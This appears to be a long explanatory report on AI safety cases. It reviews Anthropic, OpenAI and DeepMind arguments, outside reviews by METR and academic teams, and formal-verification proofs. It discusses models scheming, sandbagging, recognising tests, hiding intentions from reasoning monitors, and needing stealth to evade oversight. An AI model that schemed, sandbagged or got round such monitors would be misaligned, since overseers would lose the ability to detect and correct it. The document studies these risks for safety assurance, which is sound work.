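| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stopped it | Chance that the safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, because people have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
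| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1, which isn't in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the checks that Anthropic relies on. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because a lack of evidence of serious misalignment is much less reassuring if the models can get around those checks.

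So if Claim 1 is false, several other claims become weaker at once, much as a common-cause failure defeats several safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when Claim 1 is true there is a 5% chance of hidden misalignment and a 10% chance that the safeguards miss it, or 0.5% for both. Suppose also that Claim 1 has a 10% chance of being false, and that both figures rise to 50% if it is. The overall chance is then:

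0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 25% ≈ 3%

That is six times the original figure, even though Claim 1 is very probably true.

Four sub-claims support Claim 3. Earlier models that Anthropic trained in similar ways didn't turn out to be severely misaligned. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. They also think the training of the new models was unlikely to produce misalignment that stayed hidden until deployment, and that their tests for bad behaviour would probably have revealed it.

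Testing with deliberately misaligned models is like planting wrong drafts to see whether the ward's pharmacist catches them, and it has the same weakness. If the planted misalignment is more obvious than the natural kind, catching it is only weak evidence that the natural kind would be caught. The LessWrong author considers this the weak sub-claim, and Anthropic became less confident in it after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

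Part of Claim 5 is a four-step argument. A model with harmful goals would probably attempt harm many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then act in time. This reasoning is much weaker when a single attempt is enough to cause the harm. Anthropic applies it only to reversible harm and makes a separate argument about irreversible harm.

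### Is the list of pathways complete?

Claim 7 is that the "threat modeling is sufficient", so little harm should come through pathways that aren't on the list. Anthropic at least treats this as a claim that needs an argument, as Hawkins does for the insulin pump's hazards.

The argument seems thin, though. The LessWrong author finds it unsatisfying and takes it to mean roughly that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could come up with. Anthropic could have two teams list pathways separately and publish the overlap, as researchers did with the hospital FMEAs. If the overlap were small, readers would know to expect more pathways than those listed.

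Claim 7 takes up about two pages and Claim 3 about twelve. Length is a poor measure of quality, and it is easier to fill pages with test results than with reasons why a list is complete. But a missing pathway could matter more than a few more pages of tests on the pathways already listed.

Anthropic's four stated limitations are doubts about its other claims:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine Claim 1.
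- Capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger. Experience with earlier models would then be a poor guide.
- Models might realise more often than Anthropic believes that they are in a test. Their good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which would undermine Claim 4.

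In eliminative argumentation these would be residual doubts, and Anthropic deserves credit for putting them in one place. None of the four headings covers the possibility that the list of pathways is incomplete.

Most of the chapter is therefore a success argument. Claims 1 to 6 give reasons why the models are probably well behaved, too weak to succeed or likely to be caught. Under Claim 8, nobody is likely to misalign a model on purpose, because it would be hard to do undetected and few people would have a motive. The search for failures appears in the list of pathways, the tests where researchers try to catch a model misbehaving, and the limitations.

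That search was also incomplete when Anthropic published the report, because the company hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute. Those transcripts are directly relevant to Claim 2, which is about the harm to expect from misalignment already observed. Anthropic told its readers about this gap, whereas BAE Systems did not disclose the Nimrod's open hazards.

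### Moving the threshold and switching off the filter

A developer can make a safety case easier to write by changing what it has to show. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help would-be weapon makers but don't meet the new threshold.

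The new wording may well describe the danger better, but it makes "the model is below the threshold" a weaker claim than before. Someone comparing this report with earlier ones could easily miss the change.

The 133 million chats in the headline are an example of a much simpler failure. Even if a developer has excellent evidence that a filter blocks dangerous requests, that evidence doesn't apply while the filter is off. The ward's FMEA listed the same kind of failure for its dose limit.

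### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI wants something like a safety case much earlier, while a model is still in training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the scores it gets.

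OpenAI says these documents would ideally be full safety cases. It calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the documents can yet be as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the guidelines require. The documents should cover three things: how the training avoids teaching the model bad behaviour, how the company confines the model, and how it watches what the model does. Then:

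1. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
2. The training team has to respond to it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company immediately starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

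The dissent report is close to a counter-case, and it gives someone the role of critic, which Kelly found was often unfilled. Under the fourth step, an argument can become invalid after it has been approved. Under a similar rule, the ward would stop using the assistant if the supplier changed it without new tests.

Much depends on whether the critics feel free to write a convincing dissent. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny breaking the company's norms and say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and they don't say that anyone lost a job for writing a dissent report. But colleagues who read about the dismissals might still soften their own reports.

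The guidelines describe what OpenAI thinks a good safety case should contain, and Bu reports that the company was still putting them into practice. We can't judge from the guidelines how good OpenAI's actual safety cases are.

### The criticism from York

An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. Tests before release, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the safety case. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York complain that the AI literature mostly skips the design decisions. In that literature, a developer usually trains a model, tests it, finds nothing too dangerous and argues that it is safe to release.

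Feakins and colleagues trace this partly to Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on decisions about deployment. The UK institute's later templates build on that work. Buhl and colleagues define their subject to include decisions about designing and training a model as well, but Feakins and colleagues think even that paper discusses the earlier stages only briefly.

The timing of some published cases supports the complaint. Anthropic published its first report on the risk of sabotage by a model in October 2025, five months after it released that model, Claude Opus 4. It said it would publish the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 "shortly after the launch". Outsiders therefore couldn't criticise the published arguments until the models were in use. This doesn't prove that the arguments came after the decisions to release the models, because a company can finish its analysis well before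 it publishes.

Some later practices address the complaint better. Anthropic's August report includes a sub-claim about the training process and a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally. OpenAI's guidelines apply during training, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) organizes the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

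Feakins and colleagues also want AI developers to keep hazard logs. They say developers already have much of the material in test results, blog posts and the system cards they publish with new models. A log would put it in one place. For example, the unread transcripts from the Mythos 5 incident could be listed as an open item assigned to a named person.

A developer that keeps a log has to decide what to record in it, and the usual AI definitions set a very high threshold. Clymer and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it involves "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. If so, a developer might never log the smaller incidents that could have warned it of a large one, as the Nimrod fleet's fuel leaks might have done.

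Even a complete log helps only if someone deals properly with the entries, which didn't happen with the Nimrod's.

### Can you do a hazard analysis before you know what a model can do?

Engine designers decide how much thrust an engine will have before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers often find out what a model can do by training and testing it. OpenAI blames "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" for the difficulty of writing rigorous safety cases. If developers can't predict a model's abilities, a hazard analysis done before training will have gaps, and they have to rely more on tests after training.

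Feakins and colleagues accept some of this, and they expect many of the quantitative methods in safety engineering to work poorly for AI. But several of the decisions they care about don't require knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. Developers can remove information about dangerous pathogens from the training data, or consider in advance whether a new design would make the model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. They can also ask, before the model is finished, what harm it could do if it turned out to be very good at hacking.

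A safety case written only for public release comes too late for six of Anthropic's eight pathways. Those six begin inside the company, so they can start as soon as its staff use the model for their work.

### What the alternatives add

Feakins and colleagues sketch a replacement safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its top-level claim is that the AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, the case covers two hazardous events: a model helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model only pretending to share its developers' aims. For each event, it sets out what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each stage.

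For the weapons branch, they go through the reasoning:

1. The danger comes from information in the training data, and there is too much data to remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it refuses dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. The developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers, which reduces the risk further.
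4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what is left. Training on people's ratings can make a model flatter its users, so the owner may also have to accept more flattery.

This layout makes some omissions easy to see. If a developer took no precautions during training, that branch would be empty. Someone also has to accept the remaining risk by name, so the developer can't leave it out of the argument.

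So far, the diagram helps much less with finding new hazards than with recording what a developer did about known ones. Feakins and colleagues took both of their hazards from existing sketches of AI safety cases, and finding a third would require a search that the diagram doesn't show. Like the ward's first safety argument, the diagram can look complete while missing a hazard that nobody thought of. The sketch is a small example, which Feakins and colleagues plan to develop.

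*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates that sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, with patterns for difficult situations such as a model that keeps changing. York's BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, which Habli, Hawkins and colleagues published in 2025, starts instead with the whole system in its setting. It includes ethical as well as technical questions and treats the AI model as one part of that system.

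On the hospital ward, a template might help the team set out a comparison between the assistant's doses and the senior doctors'. With the BIG argument, the team would be more likely to consider the tired pharmacist and the nurse typing in weights, since they are part of the system too. The BIG argument is therefore the better prompt for a failure search, though the template would be quicker to fill in. There appears to be no published test of how many hazards a team finds with either.

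### Greenblatt's forecast

In January 2025, Greenblatt argued that AI companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. He used the term for thorough, auditable arguments that a company's AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 as the first safety case from a frontier lab to address misalignment risk. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine pathways in 60 pages. Anthropic followed it with a broader *Risk Report* in February 2026, an update for Claude Mythos Preview in April and the August report. Google DeepMind has also published a safety case.

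None of Anthropic's reports offers the level of assurance Greenblatt had in mind, so they don't show that he was wrong. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and said it was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals. It also thought its general reasons for reassurance weren't enough alone, so it examined each pathway individually. Axios reported that by August 2026 Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models.

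Auditing is limited too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation organisation METR reviewed the August report's chapter on misalignment, but their only source of information was the company's internal version of the report.

Greenblatt wanted developers to concentrate on collecting evidence, and the reports do some of that. Bowman says working on real deployments revealed important constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. A report can be useful for what it discloses even if its main argument isn't convincing.

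Speed was central to the forecast, and it is still a problem. The first report took six months and covered one model. The August report covers the situation on 15 July 2026, before Anthropic released its next model, Opus 5.

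## What did outside reviewers find missing from published AI safety cases?

Outside reviewers have found undefined terms, thin evidence and routes to harm that the developers' arguments didn't cover. They have also agreed with some of the developers' conclusions. In one case, six people spent three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend.

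### DeepMind's argument

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument in two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about what it is and where it is running to make use of those facts.
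- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the logic is:

H only if S·A

S′ + A′, so H′

This works like a fault tree with a single cut set. DeepMind gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and argued that it fell short on both. DeepMind explained why a model would need so much stealth by comparing it with an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

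The logic is valid, so a critic has to show either that the tests were weak or that the tree has another cut set, and the reviewers tried to show both.

### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each gave the project about a day a week, which added up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent.

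1. The team studied the method and the background reading.
2. Each person read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. The team examined the scope of the case, checked its logic and drew a model of the system it was supposed to cover.
4. They brainstormed their own risk pathways and worked out four in more detail.
5. They weighed the test results and looked for facts that contradicted DeepMind's assumptions.
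6. They wrote three counter-cases.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. People who do that for three months will almost certainly find something to object to, so the number of objections matters less than their content.

### No hazard log and no definition of harm

DeepMind described how a scheming model might do damage by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. The reviewers considered this list a useful start, but found no hazard log, no ratings of severity or likelihood, and no argument that the list was complete. They also saw no sign that DeepMind had used a recognised method of hazard analysis. DeepMind may have had some of this material internally, but it published none with the case.

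DeepMind also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

How much these gaps matter depends on the safety case's purpose, which the reviewers couldn't establish. DeepMind cited the case in the document it published about Gemini 2.5 Pro's capabilities and safety, which suggests it played some part in the release. But DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards they would expect for a decision to deploy a model. If DeepMind meant it as research, the missing hazard log is a minor complaint, but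 the undefined central term is still a problem.

The review also came too late to affect any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, and the review appeared almost a year after the safety case.

### Routes to harm outside the argument

The top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It didn't mention scheming, though most of the argument was about scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. That makes it fair to ask about other routes, and they found several that need neither stealth nor situational awareness:

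- **An honest mistake with too much access.** An engineer lets an AI coding assistant change the settings of an important service. A colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. The service later fails under a normal load, taking down systems that airlines and hospitals rely on.
- **Gradual over-reliance.** Staff hand over more and more work to a model that has done it well so far, until nobody understands the software well enough to notice a serious fault. The model doesn't have to be misaligned for this to happen.

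In a fault tree, these would be extra cut sets, and DeepMind's tests provide no evidence about them. The second resembles what happens on the hospital ward when the pharmacist comes to trust the dosing assistant.

The reviewers also doubted that a model needs to have both abilities itself. A model that can't work out where it is running may not need to if its instructions or its notes from earlier tasks include that information. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that a model lacked both abilities, not just one.

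These pathways came from a brainstorm, and their plausibility ratings are the reviewers' judgement. Nobody has shown that any of them was likely at Google. But anyone claiming that a model *could not* cause severe harm has to address unlikely pathways too. DeepMind could have avoided much of this criticism by limiting the claim to scheming, which is one of the changes the reviewers recommend.

### Does severe harm require great stealth?

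DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Its diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered two accidents as counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The reviewers estimated that Britain alone lost $2 billion or more.

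On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using faulty code. Within 45 minutes it had sent more than four million orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

In both cases, someone had access to a system in which a single change could do enormous damage, and the usual checks didn't catch the mistake. If honest engineers can do this by accident, without needing to hide anything, a model trying to do damage probably wouldn't need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

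The examples are weaker than they appear, though. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's outage meets that threshold but might not meet DeepMind's. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to decide the exact threshold. That definition is loose enough that DeepMind could dismiss almost any counter-example as too small.

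The CrowdStrike outage is also an imperfect guide to sabotage, because it was an accident. It did its damage at once, whereas a model whose plan takes months has to avoid discovery for that long. The outage is therefore strong evidence against the premise as DeepMind wrote it, but only weak evidence against the idea that a long plot requires stealth.

### The three counter-cases

In their counter-cases, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that DeepMind hadn't shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro wouldn't cause severe harm, not that it would.

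**The tests can't support the claim.** Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check much the same thing: whether the model notices that it has to edit a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers therefore count only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they think only two provide much support for DeepMind's claim. The model might also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out.

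The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm usually have to meet a failure probability of around 1 in a billion, which testing alone can't demonstrate. NASA's fault tree guide also warns against trusting any calculated probability that low.

**DeepMind relied too much on human oversight.** It didn't say who would check the model's work, how quickly they could act or who could switch the model off. AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can review. Many copies of one model may also share a flaw and fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being caught.

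Aviation and nuclear regulators examine the organisation behind a product as well as the product itself. DeepMind's case didn't cover how the company controls changes to a model after testing, how it checks the test software, who can resist commercial pressure, or whether its safety staff are competent. This objection would apply to most AI safety cases, not just DeepMind's, and the reviewers themselves say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field.

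The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark 10 of them as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. They object that DeepMind reached its conclusion without resolving those doubts, estimating the remaining risk, or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

### What did the structured search add?

The reviewers' pooled notes from their first, unstructured reading already contained many of the concerns in the final review. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering spotted more. A few experienced people reading the case separately and comparing notes might therefore have found much of what mattered in a fraction of the time. However, the team had studied the method the week before, so their first reading wasn't completely fresh.

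When the team went back to its first notes at the end, it found four significant points that the structured work hadn't developed:

- The case was about whether the model could scheme, and not about how inclined it was to do so.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have some of it.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind called the case an inability argument, but its reliance on human oversight made it look more like a control argument.

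The last point is a basic objection to the whole case. A structured search can evidently lead people away from good questions as well as towards them, so it was sensible to keep the first list and recheck it.

The structured steps seem to have mainly added detail. The team had to go through the tests one by one to notice that nine were nearly the same. They also had to read the research DeepMind cited to find that one of its two sources for the need for situational awareness also discusses failures that don't require it. The team's model of the system had eleven parts, and DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model.

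The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find important concerns, but six capable people might have found them in four months with any method, or with none. No second team spent the same time reading the case without a method. The reviewers also didn't publish their first notes in full, so we can't count how many concerns each stage produced. Bloomfield helped invent the method, which is another reason to want a comparison.

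The step they found least useful was weighing the test results with the probability ratios that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. Two members tried it and valued the close look at the evidence, but said the results were "not directly useful". They left numerical scores out of their main findings because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. They instead described the tests as giving moderate support to claims about how the model did on those tasks, and weak support to claims about what it could do in real use.

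### Reusing the case for a robot maker

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, later tried to adapt DeepMind's case for an invented company. The company makes robots that work alongside people, and it wants an AI agent to write some of their software. The team withdrew the premise about oversight that it had inherited, and considered three challenges to the claim that the company could take the agent out of use in time:

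- There may be a delay between detecting a problem and responding to it.
- The AI's capabilities may grow during the period the safety case is meant to cover.
- Some of its code may already be in products that the company has shipped.

The third is easy to miss when the safety case covers only a model inside an AI company. Switching off the agent does nothing about a robot that is already on a factory floor with faulty code. This suggests that a reviewer can find overlooked hazards by applying an argument to a new setting and checking which parts fail. But Barrett and Bloomfield also worked on the April review, so the exercise isn't independent support for its findings.

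### How sure can a reader be of the hacking template?

Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the UK AI Security Institute's template for an inability argument about hacking relies on a quick response to new kinds of attack. The developer would detect any such attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and take the model offline within another day.

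Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how sure a reader would have to be of each part of this small argument. It has seven components, including the reasoning that connects the claims. If all seven have to hold and they are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires a confidence p in each of:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

Few people could be 99.3% sure that a company would notice every new kind of attack within a day, or that its executives would switch off a profitable model on schedule. The full safety case has many more parts, so each would need to be even more certain.

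The study acknowledges that each uncertain claim added to the calculation lowers the total, so an author who states ten assumptions gets a worse score than one who leaves them unstated. The calculation is more useful as a warning about long chains of claims than as a way to grade a safety case.

The researchers also had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play 50 experts and estimate how likely each of eight doubts about the template was to be justified. The template itself had already listed all eight. Seven of them got estimates between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but 50 copies of one model can easily share the same mistake. The doubts are more informative than the percentages. One was that victims may keep serious attacks secret, so the developer might not hear of them within a day.

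Mylius applied STPA to another published sketch of an AI safety case and identified causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had far more access to Anthropic than the April reviewers had to DeepMind. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4, asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and interviewed an employee to check the answers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

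Nobody could have made the reviewers' most valuable discovery from the public version of the report alone. Anthropic relied partly on reading the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which works less well if training has pressured the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

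An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR didn't think any of the issues changed the overall conclusion.

Anthropic's next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR's reviewers again agreed that the risk was very low. But they said they would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Their agreement therefore rested partly on that record rather than on Anthropic's argument, and a few weeks without a major incident is weak evidence about rare disasters.

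Outside reviewers' two main objections were that Anthropic's model might have recognised that it was being tested, and that there was little evidence of the limits of what it could do. For that evidence, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Three originally said that the model could likely be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said that this was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, which left none of the 16 saying that it could be done within three months. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on the five.

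METR also noticed that the new report left out an assumption stated in the 2025 report, that no other AI company used Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's argument about sabotage at those companies is much weaker if one of them does. Comparing a safety case with its previous version is an easy way to find such omissions.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's comments, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though it allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove only sensitive information.

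METR paid less attention to whether Anthropic's list of risk pathways was complete. In both reviews it accepted without objection that a low risk from the listed pathways meant a low risk overall. Yet Anthropic had cut the list from nine pathways to eight between the two reports, dropping the one about leaks that sabotage the developer. In 2025 METR did make a smaller point about coverage, that Anthropic had concentrated on a model doing safety research badly and had given too little thought to a model steering researchers towards the wrong projects.

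Anthropic's separate argument about AI that automates AI research had a larger omission. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the argument missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. A model could make all researchers much faster without being able to replace any of them.

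## What can be done about failures that nobody thinks to list?

METR's reviewers had thought of one way for AI to speed up research that Anthropic had left out, so they noticed the omission. But nobody can point out a hazard that everyone has missed. The completeness problem is that a team has no direct way to show that its list of hazards leaves nothing out.

In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby contrasts a missing hazard with weak evidence. If a team has run too few tests, readers can estimate how much that should lower their confidence. A missing hazard leaves a gap of unknown size, and confidence in the whole case collapses when someone finds it. The best remedy Rushby can offer is a hazard analysis that records the method the team used and how diligently it worked. That record helps reviewers, but the hospital FMEA teams followed a recognised method and still missed 9 of the 22 incidents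 that staff had reported.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of a system and its surroundings, which would let engineers assess more rigorously whether their safety requirements are complete, although whoever builds such a model can also leave something out of it.

### Arguing from a condition that always holds

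The best reason to use success arguments is that, unlike a list of failures, they can cover failures nobody has thought of. If engineers can show that some condition always holds, and that a certain harm can't happen while it holds, they have ruled out every way that harm could happen, foreseen or not.

Suppose the hospital ward keeps a drug only in small vials, each holding too little to harm even the smallest child, and a locked cabinet releases one vial per patient per day. No patient can then get an overdose from that cabinet, whether through a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms, a software fault or something that has never happened before, so nobody has to list the possible causes.

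Nuclear engineers do something similar. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how protection systems in nuclear plants enforce limits on quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow without depending on detailed sensing of the reactor core. If the pressure gets too high, the system can respond without anyone knowing why it rose.

### The proofs for 123 software libraries

A mathematical proof is the strictest argument of this kind. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers normally look for crashes in such libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd or damaged files. Anthropic turned these tests into proofs:

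1. It took existing fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software.
2. It rewrote the expected result of each test as a precise statement: for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof of that statement for the compiled program, which is the version a computer runs.
4. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, accepted or rejected each one.

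A 64 MB file contains about half a billion bits, so the number of possible files is roughly 2 multiplied by itself half a billion times. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them, but the proof covers them all.

The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian news site for open-source software. That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't need to read the proofs because Rocq checks every step.

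Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

So the attempt to prove safety also worked as a search for failures, which counts against Leveson's view that people who argue for safety stop noticing danger. The writer of a prose safety case can skip an awkward step, whereas Rocq rejects a proof with a gap in it. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have had a second copy of Claude spend the same few weeks just looking for bugs, and that copy might have found as many.

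### What the proofs assume

The guarantee has several limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

- The proofs cover 239 particular entry points, so a program that uses a library in some other way may have no guarantee.
- They apply to programs that do one thing at a time and have a fixed amount of memory.
- They rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. A copy compiled for another type is a different program.
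- They don't show that the libraries have no other bugs.

A reader may still have to take a lot on trust, as Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal shows. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's code, such as that old messages stay secret if someone later steals a key. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. The proof rules out every attack that would break the stated properties, provided those 26,000 lines are right. Otherwise, it may prove something that isn't true of the real app.

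### When the condition is the wrong one

A program can do the wrong thing without crashing, for example by accepting every password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. They rarely produce the signals that automatic tools look for, and a program proven never to crash can still contain them.

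The condition can also be wrong in a way that makes it too easy to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, repeat an example in which researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false statement to translate into formal mathematics:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The system added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part can never be true, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. A proof checker would therefore accept the false statement. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they benefit if customers believe that formal verification takes expertise, but anyone can check the example.

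Experts write bad specifications too, though perhaps not often. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, looks back on nine years of HACL\*, a verified encryption library that Firefox and Linux use. Twice, the developers found that the specification was wrong, so they had to change both the code and its proof.

### When the system is drawn too narrowly

HACL\*'s users more often found bugs in code outside the proof. The library has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and another 1,800 unverified lines, about 1% of the total, that help it run on different machines.

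In another example, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved it correct using Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of their main theorems was:

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every x smaller than 1 gigabyte

The blogger behind *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) removed the proofs and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent then attacked the program with about 105 million fuzzing runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere:

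- The part that opens archives believed whatever size a file claimed to be. A 156-byte file could claim to contain billions of gigabytes and crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program depends on, could reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it.

The theorem is true, but it applies only to files that the program itself has compressed. An attacker can send any file.

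In AI, people often draw the boundary of the analysis around the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has shifted from using AI safely to making "safe AI", and argue that it should shift back. They point out elsewhere that American aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and consider software only as part of a particular aircraft. In the hospital ward example, a proof that the software blocks every dose above the limit would have prevented none of the four original failures.

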